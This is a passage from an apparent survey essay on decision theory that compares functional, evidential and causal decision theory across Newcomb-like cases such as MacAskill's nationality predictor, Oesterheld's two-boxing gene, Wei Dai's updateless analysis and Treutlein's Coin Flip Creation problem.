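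In another of Schwarz's cases, a father and son share the decision procedure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather live miserably than not at all. So according to FDT, he should have children and be miserable. The father corresponds to the distant copy, except that the son already knows what his father did. EDT therefore disagrees with FDT about the son, though the two agree about the program twins. The son knows he exists whatever he decides, so his decision gives him no further evidence about whether he exists.

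### A rule with its own place in the diagram

In an ordinary causal diagram of Newcomb's problem, a point called something like "predisposition" has to explain why the choice and the prediction go together. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, replace it with something more exact. They give each variable a partner, its mechanism, which fixes how that variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is the decision rule, meaning what the agent would do in each situation she might find herself in. Newcomb's problem then looks like this:

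```
Decision rule  ------->  Way of predicting
      |                          |
      v                          v
  Decision                  Prediction
      |                          |
      +------->  Payoff  <-------+
```

The agent's decision and the predictor's way of predicting both depend on her rule, so the decision and the prediction have a common source. On EDT, she conditions on her decision, which tells her about her rule and therefore about the prediction. On CDT, she sets her decision by intervention, which removes the arrow from her rule to the decision and leaves the prediction unchanged. On FDT, she sets her rule, and both the decision and the prediction change accordingly.

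For the program twins, "setting the rule" can mean two things. A technician could alter the compiled program in your machine but not the one in your copy's machine. The source code would then be a common cause of two separate rules, and changing yours would not change your copy's. Or we can imagine the source code compiling differently wherever anybody compiles it, which would change both rules. MacDermott and colleagues call these the physical and the logical notion of causation, and FDT needs the logical one. A causal theorist who chose between rules instead of acts, but kept the physical notion, would take one box in Newcomb's problem and still defect against her twin.

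The two notions also differ in how anyone could test them. An experimenter can in principle learn what an act causes by randomly assigning acts to people like the chooser, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignments. Nobody knows what the corresponding experiment would be for a logical intervention. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem, because they can't say, even in principle, how FDT's followers would find out what they need to know.

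### Scots and the English

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that FDT applies to most Newcomb problems. He imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and that the predictor knows only which of these you are and has no model of your reasoning. In another example, the predictor has painted the transparent box green because it knows that green is your favourite colour and that you will struggle not to pick the box up. A predictor needs to do only slightly better than chance, so there are many more ways to predict a choice without copying the chooser's reasoning than by copying it.

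In the style of the last diagram, the nationality case is:

```
                 +-->  Decision rule  -->  Choice
Nationality  ----+
                 +-->  Prediction     -->  Opaque box
```

Setting the rule removes the arrow from nationality to the rule, so the contents of the box don't change and a follower of FDT takes both boxes. The test with binding promises leads to the same choice, because promising to take one box wouldn't make anyone Scottish. MacAskill thinks this leaves FDT without much of its motivation, because its supporters started from the intuition that one should take one box, which didn't seem to depend on how the predictor made its predictions.

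Several people who commented on MacAskill's essay replied that two-boxing is plainly right here. An Englishwoman who knows that the predictor never fills the box for the English can't get the million by leaving the $1,000 behind. They are right, but EDT also recommends two-boxing in this case, since knowing her nationality screens off her choice from the prediction, just as knowing her group did with category statistics. The two theories differ only if she doesn't know her nationality or doesn't know how the predictor uses it. Suppose she was adopted and doesn't know her nationality, like the adopted person in the Norwegian and Italian town. She then takes one box on EDT and both on FDT. MacAskill's point holds in this version, and anyone who takes one box because one-boxers end up rich should prefer EDT to FDT.

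Abram Demski, who defends FDT, answers that its supporters needn't want to take one box in every case where evidentialists would. He also suggests that FDT might still recommend one box here, because the regularity among Scots may depend on how people like the chooser reason. For example, she might be a Scot who, like a tenth of all Scots, read a certain fairy tale as a child, and the tale might partly explain why she takes both boxes. If her reasoning had led her to take one box, theirs might have led them to do the same. He concedes that a tenth may be too few to change the prediction.

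Whether too few Scots share her reasoning depends on how the predictor uses its statistics. Suppose that 60% of Scots take one box, and that 70% would if all the readers of the fairy tale switched to one-boxing. A predictor that goes by the majority expects every Scot to take one box in both cases, so the switch doesn't change its prediction. But suppose the predictor matches the statistics by expecting a random 60% of Scots to take one box, and would raise this to 70% after the switch. The switch then adds 0.1 to her chance of the million, which is worth $100,000, and she gives up only $1,000. With such a predictor, it would be enough if one Scot in 500 shared her reasoning. So the argument that other people have decision procedures too can work even if few of them reason as she does.

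Demski's reply works only if the Scots compute the same function, which is doubtful. A fairy tale might make several children more inclined to trust a stranger's promise, but leave each of them to reason about boxes in her own way thirty years later. They would share an influence, as people with the same lesion do, but supposing that one of them reached a different conclusion would be no reason to suppose that the rest did. If they did compute the same function from the same information, they would be like the program twins, and that would be the case for one-boxing, rather than their being Scottish. Demski's reply therefore works for only some regularities, and telling which ones would require an account of when two people's reasoning counts as the same.

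### From a regularity to a predictor

MacAskill also thinks that FDT's advice must switch at some arbitrary point. In his example, a physical condition, S, inclines people to take one box and also causes money to be in the box, without any agent being involved. S is like the lesion, so a follower of FDT takes both boxes. In a second version, an agent looks at S, sees that it will make somebody a one-boxer, and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that FDT's supporters would now want to take one box, because somebody has made a prediction. Yet it is hard to see why the influence of S should matter more when it passes through an agent, which might be very simple or only half understand what it was doing. S itself could also be made more and more complicated until it resembled a predictor. Somewhere in that series, a tiny physical difference would change what you ought to do under FDT.

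One commenter denies that the advice would switch when the agent appears. S comes before the decision whether or not anyone looks at it, so looking at it doesn't make the money depend on the chooser's reasoning. This seems right, and the same is true when a predictor measures people's height. This argument removes the problem for an agent who merely reads S, but not for a series of cases in which S gradually turns into a model of the chooser.

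Another reply is that sudden switches are harmless. If the price of one hotel gradually rises, at some point a traveller should book the other. But at that point the two hotels are equally good value, so little depends on which she picks. In MacAskill's series, however, the value of taking one box seems to jump by hundreds of thousands of dollars at a single step.

The comparison with hotels would hold if dependence came in degrees. Let d be the amount by which the chance of the million would rise if the output of her procedure were one box and not two. FDT then favours one box when

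d × $1,000,000 > $1,000, that is, when d > 0.001

If d grows smoothly as S becomes more like a model of her, the advice changes when d reaches 0.001, where the two options are worth the same. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a flaw in the predictor's model weakens the dependence without removing it. But nobody can work out d from the predictor's record. In the adopted woman's case, the record might be excellent while d is zero. So answering the charge of arbitrariness requires a way to say how far one process computes what another does.

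### Which program a machine is running

According to MacAskill, no fact settles whether two machines run the same algorithm. He describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so it runs a different algorithm. If the sign marks positive numbers there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. Nothing in the machines themselves determines which reading is right. Yet on FDT you should take one box if the predictor ran your algorithm, and might have to take two if it didn't.

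He adds that most accounts of what it takes for a physical process to run an algorithm make things worse, because they rely on some way of matching physical states to steps of the algorithm, and there are usually many ways to do this. Part of the American economy might happen to match the chooser's procedure. If she supposed that her procedure had a different output, she would then have to suppose that the economy was different too.

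This difficulty arises for predictors, who needn't resemble the people they predict, but not for the program twins, because you can interpret both machines in the same way. One commenter replies that the two calculators plainly correspond, and that so do a chooser who outputs "two-box" and a simulation of her that outputs "deux boîtes". On this view, the chooser need only ask what follows if both give the answer that means one box. Demski adds that anyone who thinks minds are computations already needs facts about which computation a brain is running. Needing such facts would be a reason to hope they exist, but it doesn't show that they do.

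The argument resumed online in the summer of 2026. A critic maintained that FDT gives no advice at all until someone explains how to reason about a function having an output that it doesn't have. An obvious repair is to ask what you would expect if you *learned* that your procedure outputs one box, but this turns FDT into a form of EDT. It would then recommend one box to the adopted woman and advise someone who might have the lesion against smoking.

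MacDermott and colleagues had already described the resulting theory, on which an agent conditions on her decision rule and doesn't update on her observations. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only observable correlations, and they find that it differs from FDT only in problems that philosophers think may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion. Category predictors make the difference harder to dismiss, because the adopted woman's situation is well defined.

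In reply to the critic, a defender of FDT conceded that FDT's definitions are weak and proposed a more practical version. The chooser looks for a correspondence between her own decision process and something else in the world, even if their inputs and outputs are labelled differently. She relies on it only if she can construct it, check it and gain by acting on it, and otherwise follows CDT. She can meet these conditions with a simulation of herself but not with her nationality. With a perceptive human judge, the connection is real but usually too loose to use. The defender accepts that the advice switches at some point between these cases, and that two people facing the same predictor might rightly choose differently because one can find a correspondence that the other can't.

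This version gives usable advice, and it makes the minus signs harmless. Accepting it also means accepting MacAskill's claim about nationality, since a Scot could hardly ever show that other Scots' reasoning corresponds to hers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to evaluate. MacAskill would apply CDT separately to acts and to characters, so defecting can be the right act even if a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Supporters of FDT don't accept that the best procedure could lead to anything but the best act.

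### When the predictor runs a copy of the chooser

Neal would take both boxes from any predictor that uses categories, but he thinks a nearly perfect predictor is a different case. A predictor can improve by using more attributes, eventually including the strengths of the connections between individual nerve cells. But a description that detailed fits only one person, so the predictor can't count the choices of other people who match it. To use the description, the predictor would have to know how a brain works and follow the participant's brain through its deliberation. Neal thinks this means simulating the participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and may always be.

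On a functionalist view of the mind, what makes something a thought or an experience is the role it plays and not what it is made of. The simulation would then be conscious, and its experience would be just like the participant's. So if you find yourself in front of the boxes, you can't tell whether you are the participant or the simulation. Neal argues that CDT itself then recommends one box. Let s be your probability of being the simulation. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If you are the participant, it costs you $1,000. One box has the higher causal value when

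s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

which holds whenever s is above about 0.001. If the two possibilities are equally likely, one box is better by $499,500.

Neal admits that this may seem to break the rules of Newcomb's problem, in which the boxes are already full or empty when you start to think. His calculation also assumes that the simulation wants the participant to be rich. A commenter on MacAskill's essay describes a more narrowly selfish person, who reasons that if she is the simulation, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so the money can't do her any good. She takes both boxes because the $1,000 is all that her choice could gain her.

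If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, Neal finds that it may be best to choose at random. For example, a predictor might run a hundred simulations and go by the majority. Someone who takes both boxes one time in ten, with an independent random draw each time, would almost certainly still find the million, and would sometimes get the extra $1,000 as well.

Carlsmith points out that CDT still recommends defecting in his twin case when you don't know which twin you are. A simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the box, but neither twin's choice causes anything in the other's room. Whichever twin you are, you get $1,000 more by defecting.

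FDT and CDT would also disagree again if the predictor could predict you without a conscious simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's model to be a set of notes on scratch paper. You can be sure that you aren't a set of notes, so CDT again recommends taking both boxes, while FDT still recommends taking one. The critic of 2026 stipulated that the simulation isn't conscious, and said he therefore knew he wasn't it. One reply was that if this knowledge affected his choice, the simulation would no longer predict him well. An accurate simulation would also have to conclude that it wasn't the simulation, and it would be wrong.

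The defender of FDT considered a chooser who could detect whether she was in a simulation. Her best policy would be to take one box if she was in a simulation and both if she wasn't, which would earn her $1,001,000.

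## A gene for taking both boxes

In the forum post *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, Caspar Oesterheld imagines a predictor that ignores your reasoning and looks only at your DNA. A study has found that most people who take both boxes in problems like Newcomb's carry a certain gene, and that people who take one box don't. The predictor puts the million in the opaque box if you lack the gene and leaves the box empty if you carry it. You don't know whether you carry the gene or how it affects people.

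Suppose that 90% of two-boxers carry the gene and no one-boxers do. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $1,000,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. With no one-boxers carrying the gene, EDT favours one box if more than 1 in 1,000 two-boxers carry it. CDT recommends taking both boxes, since nothing you do now affects your DNA. Oesterheld presumed that most readers of Less Wrong would take one box.

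He then compared the problem with an example about chewing gum. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, used gum in place of cigarettes because everyone knows that real cigarettes cause cancer. One study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A later study finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and reports these death rates:

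| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% | 99% |
| CGTA absent | 8% | 11% |

Gum kills the bacteria that form abscesses, so it helps everybody. The researchers suggest that carriers are so prone to abscesses that natural selection has given them a tendency to chew. The two studies are slightly inconsistent, since combining people who die at rates of 89% and 8% can't give an overall death rate of 90%. But the same pattern appears if 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers carry CGTA. Then 81% of chewers and 20% of non-chewers die, although chewing lowers the risk for both carriers and non-carriers.

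Oesterheld's predictor only translates genes into money, so he leaves it out of his simplified diagram. The two cases then look like this:

```
Taking both boxes  <---  Two-boxing gene  --->  Empty box

Chewing gum        <---  CGTA             --->  Throat abscess
```

Chewing gum corresponds to taking the extra $1,000, because each brings a small benefit whichever gene you have. Yudkowsky's diagram also has an arrow from gum to abscesses, because gum helps by protecting against them, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

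*Decision theory and “winning”* says people agree almost unanimously that you should chew the gum. Non-chewers are healthier on average, and they could ask a chewer why she isn't healthy if she's so smart. She can answer that they have better genes, not better judgement. In *An odd decision theory*, Pruss (2025) imagines a gene that leads to a horrible death and also makes people very likely to choose one flavour of ice cream over another. The simplest application of EDT recommends always choosing the other flavour, and Pruss calls this recommendation silly.

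Some commenters on Oesterheld's post would take both boxes and chew the gum, and at least one would take one box and refuse to smoke in the lesion case. Both positions are consistent, but it is harder to explain why anyone would chew the gum and take only one box.

### Urges and opinions

Oesterheld suspects that people assume CGTA works through an urge and overlook the possibility that it changes what a carrier thinks about EDT and CDT, which the gum story doesn't rule out. If it worked through an urge, a carrier who had read the study could notice and override it, so the tickle defence would apply.

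It is less clear how the two-boxing gene would influence your choice. It might make you certain that you have it or that you don't, so that taking both boxes seems obviously better. It might draw you towards CDT or change how you interpret the study. Even a provisional decision to take one box might not be evidence that you lack the gene, because carriers might often make that decision and then change their minds. You would then learn whether you have the gene only by making your final choice.

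But even when a gene affects a choice through an urge, the choice can still be evidence of whether someone has the gene. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about Ahmed's book, describes a gene that causes cancer and also gives its carriers an overwhelming desire to smoke. Carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, so they smoke, which is the right choice under both EDT and CDT. A woman without the gene slightly prefers smoking, but she can't tell how strong her desire is. If she abstains, she can be confident that she isn't a carrier, so she should abstain under EDT but smoke under CDT. An evidentialist might object that she can't apply EDT without knowing what she wants. According to the post, decision theory requires her to do what is best given her actual desires, which she might do without knowing what they are.

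A gene could also act after the decision. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version of the smoking case in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replied that a person in this position can choose only whether to try, and that trying is no evidence about the gene. Similarly, a two-boxing gene might make carriers pick up both boxes whatever they had decided. It would be very good news to find that you had picked up only one box, but since deciding to do so would be no evidence about whether you had the gene, even on EDT you should try to take both.

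EDT therefore recommends taking one box only if the gene influences the decision itself in a way you can't detect beforehand. Oesterheld is probably right that people imagine the two-boxing gene this way but imagine CGTA differently.

### People who decide as you do

One commenter would take both boxes if the people in the study had been bad at decision theory or hadn't known about the study's results. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if everyone followed CDT, everyone who heard about the gum research would chew, with or without CGTA. Chewing would then be evidence of the gene only among people who hadn't heard about the research.

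Imagine a study of 1,000 people, of whom 400 carry the two-boxing gene. In this study, 900 people choose on impulse, and the other 100 know about the gene and think the problem through. The gene affects impulses but not careful reasoning:

| | Two-boxers | Carriers among them | One-boxers | Carriers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive (900) | 400 | 340 (85%) | 500 | 20 (4%) |
| Reflective (100) | 50 | 20 (40%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
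| Everyone | 450 | 360 (80%) | 550 | 40 (7%) |

The totals for everyone give EDT values of about $927,000 for one box and $201,000 for both. But a woman who knows that she is reflective should use the figures for reflective people, which give $600,000 for one box and $601,000 for both. So she should take both boxes, even on EDT. As Neal notes, Eells distinguished beliefs about a randomly selected participant from beliefs about the person deciding, and her beliefs about herself should guide her choice.

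This may explain much of the difference in people's intuitions. The chewers in the gum study presumably just liked gum, and someone who considers CGTA when deciding whether to chew isn't much like them. But the people in the study of two-boxers faced a choice like yours. Oesterheld makes them even more like you by supposing that the experimenters told them about an earlier study, real or invented, so that they had the same information as you.

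It is still unclear how similar the people in the comparison group have to be. Another commenter asks whether someone who takes one box only because EDT recommends it should compare herself with all one-boxers or just with other reluctant ones. The commenter says that if the group consisted of exact physical copies of you, you should obviously do what made most of them win. But exact copies would all have the same genes and, barring randomness, make the same choice, so they couldn't show how the gene varies with the choice. The people in a useful comparison group share the traits you know you have, including how you came to your decision, but some carry the gene and others don't.

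The stronger the correlation, the harder it is to assume that you're an exception. One commenter guessed that the gene would match people's choices about 70% of the time and expected to be in the other 30%. Oesterheld asked whether someone who learned that the figure was 99.9% would assume they were in the remaining 0.1%. The commenter answered that so strong a correlation would be evidence that genes shape thinking far more than he had believed, and might make this a real Newcomb problem. Neal similarly points out that it is much harder to think of yourself as an exception when a predictor is right 99.99% of the time than when it is right 90% of the time.

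### How the predictor found the gene

Yudkowsky thinks you should chew the gum even if CGTA changed how people reason. He imagines a world in which most people instinctively follow a simple form of EDT and avoid gum, while CGTA turns its carriers into a different kind of decision theorist, who chews it. Louie, who doesn't know whether he has the gene, might think that if he avoided gum, he would probably turn out not to have it. But if he is a carrier, he is imagining that he avoids gum while other carriers, who use the same decision procedure, go on chewing. If their procedure led them to avoid gum, nobody would chew, so avoiding gum would no longer be evidence about anyone's genes, and the carriers' death rate would rise from 89% to 99%.

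The same reasoning doesn't settle whether to take one box or both. Suppose the procedure that carriers of the two-boxing gene follow recommended taking one box instead. If the predictor kept basing its predictions on the gene, the box they took would still be empty, and each carrier would give up the $1,000 in the other box. If the predictor stopped using the gene, each might gain a million dollars.

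Wei Dai noticed that the answer depends on how the predictor chose the gene. Dai had devised updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT on which you likewise choose your procedure's output and not just a single act. He gave this analysis in reply to Oesterheld:

1. It is a matter of logic whether followers of UDT take one box or two in this problem, so only one answer is consistent. A follower of UDT reasons as if she were choosing which answer that is.
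2. If they take one box, the genes that correlate with two-boxing are those that cause compulsions or lead to unrelated decision procedures. If they take both, genes for following UDT also correlate with two-boxing.
3. Suppose the predictor picks a gene at random from all human genes, and fills your box if you lack it. Dai imagines it doing this separately in many parallel worlds, and you live in one where it happened to pick a gene correlated with two-boxing. What followers of UDT do has no bearing on which genes it picks. The same boxes are full either way, and taking both brings an extra $1,000, so they should take both.
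4. Suppose instead that the predictor looks for the most common gene correlated with two-boxing. If followers of UDT take both boxes, this may be the gene for UDT, and their boxes will then be empty. If they take one, their gene no longer correlates with two-boxing, so the predictor uses a different gene and fills their boxes. They should take one.

For example, imagine a town of 1,000 people. A gene makes 300 of them follow UDT, and a different gene makes 200 others grab both boxes without thinking. The remaining 500 have neither gene and take one box. If the predictor looks for the most common gene correlated with two-boxing, the results are:

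| Followers of UDT | Gene the predictor uses | Full boxes | Winnings of each follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | Gene for UDT | 700 | $1,000 |
| Take one box | Gene for grabbing | 800 | $1,000,000 |

Now suppose the predictor picks a gene at random, and each follower of UDT lacks half of the genes it might pick. On average, she gets $500,000 if she takes one box and $501,000 if she takes both.

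Even when the predictor searches, the argument for taking one box depends on how many people follow UDT. If only 100 people in the town followed it, the predictor would use the gene for grabbing no matter what those 100 chose. Their boxes would be full, so they should take both and leave with $1,001,000 each.

Dai added that in the gum story, nobody had looked for a gene correlated with chewing gum in order to give its carriers abscesses. Oesterheld still saw no difference between a predictor that always reads the two-boxing gene and a body in which CGTA always causes abscesses. He also doubted that the random version was a Newcomb-like problem, because the predictor would usually look at an irrelevant gene. But Dai seems right about the gum, even though natural selection connected CGTA with chewing in Yudkowsky's story. Carriers were already prone to abscesses, and selection favoured chewing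 gum because it protected them. If they all stopped chewing it, they would still be prone to abscesses.

Dai thinks that people who want to take one box are tacitly imagining a predictor that searches. The 2017 forum post *Did EDT get it right all along?* argues that if such a predictor studies which genes go with which decision procedures, the genes of people who follow UDT indirectly serve as a simulation of UDT. The post therefore questions whether Oesterheld's problem is like the smoking lesion, and it proposes another case, the coin-flip creation problem, where the source of the correlation is clearer.

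Dai's distinction matters less in causal and evidential decision theory. A causal theorist takes both boxes however the predictor found the gene, because the predictor has finished searching by the time she chooses. An evidentialist takes one box in both versions if she knows the gene correlates with two-boxing among people like her. So only someone who accepts a theory like UDT or FDT can use the distinction to justify treating the two-boxing gene and CGTA differently.

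### Whether the gene leaves anything to decide

Several commenters thought that if a gene settles your choice, there is no point in asking what you should do. One argued that any real attempt to decide depends on your understanding of logic, your familiarity with common mistakes and the arguments you have heard, none of which would matter if a gene had determined the choice at birth. Another imagined a predictor that gives a million dollars to people with a gene for sneezing in bright light, then shines a light at everyone and pays a separate $1,000 to those who don't sneeze. You should hold back the sneeze if you can, but there is no point in asking whether you should if the gene makes sneezing unavoidable.

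These arguments assume that the gene bypasses reasoning. One way to test this is to suppose that the transparent box contained a bill for $1,000 that you would have to pay if you took it. If carriers still took both boxes, the gene would be working like a reflex. If they left the bill behind, their choices would depend on their reasons, even if every carrier took both boxes in the original problem. The gene might work by making certain arguments seem convincing, in which case understanding those arguments would be part of how it produced the choice. A commenter made a related point in reply to someone who thought that deliberating was a waste of effort if the gene settled everything, noting that even a deterministic chess program has to look ahead to play well.

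Real genes don't come close to determining choices like this. Discover's *Can We Blame Our Genes for Our Decisions?* quotes J. C. Barnes, who studies genetics and crime and expects that hundreds or thousands of genetic variants contribute to criminal activity but together explain only a small part of the variation in it. Certain mutations of one gene, MAOA, correlate with violence in men who had bad childhoods but have little effect in others. The effect of a gene for two-boxing might similarly depend on what people had read or who had taught them.

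A commenter called Unknowns made the opposite claim, that reading a gene is no different from reading a program's source code. Suppose the players are deterministic AI programs that can't see their own code. Unknowns, as the predictor, reads each program and puts a million in its box only if the program will take one box. The programs that take one box get the million, although their code determined their choices in advance. Unknowns thinks someone with the two-boxing gene is in the same position.

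Another commenter objected that reading one part of a program is different from working out what the whole program will do. Suppose every AI has a variable named TMP3, programs in which it is true tend to take one box, and the predictor looks only at TMP3. A program could read its own code, find that TMP3 was true, and still take both boxes, because the variable needn't control its reasoning. A predictor who worked through the whole program would have foreseen this.

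Someone else in the discussion pointed out that Unknowns needs to assume the predictor knows how the gene affects its carriers' reasoning. The predictor might have worked out that the gene leads carriers through a particular chain of reasoning that ends in taking both boxes, in which case reading the gene would be like reading the program. Or the predictor might have looked the gene up in a reference book that lists it as leading to two-boxing, without knowing why. Oesterheld says only that the gene and the choice are correlated, which doesn't show that the predictor knows anything about the carriers' reasoning.

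Unknowns is right, though, that under both EDT and CDT it doesn't matter whether the predictor reads genes or source code if the correlation is perfect and you don't know whether you have the gene. EDT recommends taking one box in either case, and CDT recommends taking both.

Under FDT the difference can matter even then. A lesion could be perfectly correlated with smoking without being the brain state that produces the decision to smoke, though one commenter would refuse to smoke in that case because they equate the two. Suppose a gene gives children perfect pitch, all of them go to the same music school, and a teacher there persuades them all to accept CDT. They all take both boxes, yet the gene contains none of the reasoning behind that choice. Under FDT, a predictor's use of this gene would be a reason to take one box only if the predictor had chosen the gene by studying how people with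 your decision procedure choose.

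## An agent made to choose one way

The Coin Flip Creation problem, which Johannes Treutlein proposed in *Did EDT get it right all along?*, makes the source of the correlation clearer than the two-boxing gene does. Omega, which predicts flawlessly and never lies, offers you the usual two boxes and tells you that it created you and flipped a coin that day. If the coin landed heads, Omega made you so that you would take one box in this problem, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it landed tails, Omega made you so that you would take both boxes, and left the opaque box empty. You don't know how the coin landed or how Omega fixed your choice. It may have given you EDT or CDT to reason with, or added one rigid rule to an otherwise ordinary brain.

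```
         +-->  Your make-up  -->  Choice
Coin  ---+
         +-->  Opaque box
```

Here a category plainly causes the choice. It also strictly determines it, since every agent made when the coin lands heads takes one box and every agent made when it lands tails takes both.

### What the theories recommend

If you take one box, the coin must have landed heads, so under EDT taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. Treutlein thinks EDT is right here, and would still be right if Omega sometimes failed, as long as the correlation stayed strong enough.

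Under CDT, your choice can't affect the coin, because it landed before you existed. If heads and tails are equally likely, taking one box has an expected value of $500,000 and taking both has an expected value of $501,000. Treutlein objects that these calculations include histories that can't happen, much as Carlsmith did about the identical copies. EDT compares only the two possible histories.

FDT is harder to apply. A coin isn't a decision procedure, so its landing doesn't seem to depend on what anybody's procedure recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares work through a similar case in which the smoking lesion determines which of two decision functions a woman runs, and she can't tell which one it is. Their method carries over to the coin. Suppose Omega installs procedure H on heads and procedure T on tails, H takes one box, and you are in fact running T. If T outputs "both", the expected payoff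 is

0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500

and if T outputs "one box", it is

0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

So T should output "both". The gain is only $500 because T has a one-in-two chance of being the procedure in control.

This calculation assumes that Omega would have installed T on tails whatever T recommended. But Omega wanted a two-boxer, so if T had recommended one box, Omega would have had to install a different procedure. Treutlein wonders whether a follower of UDT, the forerunner of FDT, might use this to argue for taking one box, since a procedure that takes one box is never installed in anyone made on tails. He then asks why she wouldn't also refuse to smoke in the lesion case. One commenter accepts the argument and says that she is choosing which of two possible worlds to live in, and that somebody else with a different procedure will face the boxes in the other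 world.

That makes the argument depend on selfishness. If she cares as much about the other person as about herself, her choice makes no difference, because whoever Omega makes on heads gets a million. Treutlein reaches the same result by imagining a quantum coin that produces equally many heads worlds and tails worlds. Someone who cares equally about all the people Omega makes is indifferent between the boxes, even under EDT.

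### The version with a simulation

In the second version, Omega flips the coin and makes you as before, but then simulates your decision and puts the million in the box only if you take one box in the simulation.

```
                            +-->  Choice
Coin  -->  Your make-up  ---+
                            +-->  Simulation  -->  Opaque box
```

A follower of FDT now has a reason to take one box, because the simulation computes the same function as she does. If we accept the simple argument that FDT recommends both boxes in the original version, the recommendations are:

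| | Coin fills the box | Simulation fills the box |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | One box |
| CDT | Both | Both |
| FDT | Both | One box |

(A causal theorist who thought she might be the simulation could also take one box, as Neal argued about very accurate predictors.)

Treutlein finds it curious that any theory should give different advice in the two versions. In both, everyone made on heads takes one box and gets $1,000,000, and everyone made on tails takes both and gets $1,000, so choice and payoff are perfectly correlated. An observer who saw only what people chose and what they won couldn't tell the versions apart.

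The two versions differ in what would happen to people whom Omega never makes. Suppose Omega occasionally made a mistake, and someone it meant to be a one-boxer turned out to be a two-boxer. In the original version, Omega has already put the million in the box because of the coin toss, so she leaves with $1,001,000. In the other version, Omega discovers the mistake by simulating her and leaves the box empty, so she gets $1,000. When a follower of FDT asks what would happen if her procedure had a different output, she is asking about someone like this. The question is irrelevant to an evidentialist if such mistakes never occur.

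But advice often changes without any change in a correlation. Causal theorists advise a smoker to quit if smoking causes cancer, but to keep smoking if a lesion causes both the smoking and the cancer, even when the correlation is the same. If that is reasonable, it isn't odd in principle for FDT's advice to change too. Treutlein's puzzle is therefore an objection to FDT only for someone who already thinks that evidence is all that matters, or who doubts that FDT's notion of dependence is as legitimate as causation.

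### The gurus and the orphans

The main objection to the problem came from a commenter on *Did EDT get it right all along?*, who imagined three gurus who bring up orphans. One teaches CDT, one EDT, and one the family of logical decision theories that includes FDT. Omega makes six children, three on heads and three on tails, and each guru gets one of each. Years later the children face the boxes. If FDT recommends taking both, this is what happens:

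| Guru teaches | What both pupils conclude | Heads pupil | Tails pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both | Takes one, gets $1,000,000 | Takes both, gets $1,000 |
| EDT | Take one | Takes one, gets $1,000,000 | Takes both, gets $1,000 |
| FDT | Take both | Takes one, gets $1,000,000 | Takes both, gets $1,000 |

Each guru has one pupil who acts against her own decision. The causal theorist made on heads decides to take both boxes but inexplicably takes only one, and the evidentialist made on tails decides to take one but takes both. Each guru's two pupils average $500,500, whichever theory they were taught. The commenter concludes that it's a mistake to credit EDT with the winnings of the pupils made on heads, since another pupil learned EDT equally well and got $1,000. The case can't test a theory about how to decide if a pupil's act doesn't follow from her decision.

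EDT itself supports this. A pupil's conclusion would be no evidence about the coin, as with a gene that acts only after the decision. Deciding on one box and deciding on both would each be worth $500,500 to her, as under CDT.

In reply, Treutlein denies that the children need to act against their conclusions. If the gurus could replace the children's decision procedures, they would undo Omega's work and the correlation would vanish. If they couldn't, something in the children must determine whether a lesson convinces them, and Omega could have influenced that. A child made on tails might listen carefully to the guru who teaches EDT, find the arguments weak, and take both boxes because she thinks she should. She would never feel unable to do what she wanted. Treutlein suggests, not quite seriously, that anyone still unconvinced by his arguments may be living in the tails world.

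He also compares this with Newcomb's problem. Suppose a predictor examined you ten years ago and you have studied with a guru since. You would feel as free as if the prediction were ten minutes old, and would discover only afterwards that the predictor had allowed for the guru. The commenter answers that he would still take one box if the predictor foresaw today's choice, including the effect of the guru's lessons, but would take both if it determined only what he would have done in an ordinary Newcomb problem ten years ago.

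Treutlein's reply restores the link between what the pupils conclude and what they do, so a pupil's conclusion can be evidence about the coin. But it doesn't make the teaching any more useful. Everyone who takes one box on EDT's advice is rich, yet the guru who teaches EDT still has one rich pupil and one poor one, because the poor one didn't believe her. A parent choosing a guru would have no reason to prefer any of them. But a pupil who has just been persuaded to take one box has excellent news about her own birth. An evidentialist thinks this kind of news is a reason to choose and a causal theorist doesn't, so they are back to their original disagreement.

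### Whether it is a decision problem at all

A reply from 2022, *No, EDT did not get it right all along*, argues that no theory gets the problem right or wrong. Asking what you should do means asking about two cases, and the problem's description already specifies what you do in each. On heads you take one box, and on tails you take both. A follower of FDT made on tails leaves with only $1,000, but this isn't because of FDT, since the coin flip had already determined that the box would be empty before she existed. On heads, Omega would have turned her into a one-boxer, and she would no longer be following FDT.

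The reply contrasts this with Newcomb's problem, where the choice may be equally predetermined. There, one can ask which decision procedure would be best to run, because the predictor may have simulated that procedure before filling the box. In the Coin Flip Creation problem, the coin determines the procedure, so according to the reply, it makes no sense to ask which one to run. The reply raises the same objection to the version with a simulation.

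This goes a little too far. You can wish that you were running a procedure that takes one box, just as you can wish that the coin had landed heads. But you can't treat the procedure as the starting point from which everything else follows, because the coin determined the procedure. In the version with a simulation, the procedure does at least determine what goes into the box. So even someone who thinks neither version is a good test should treat them separately.

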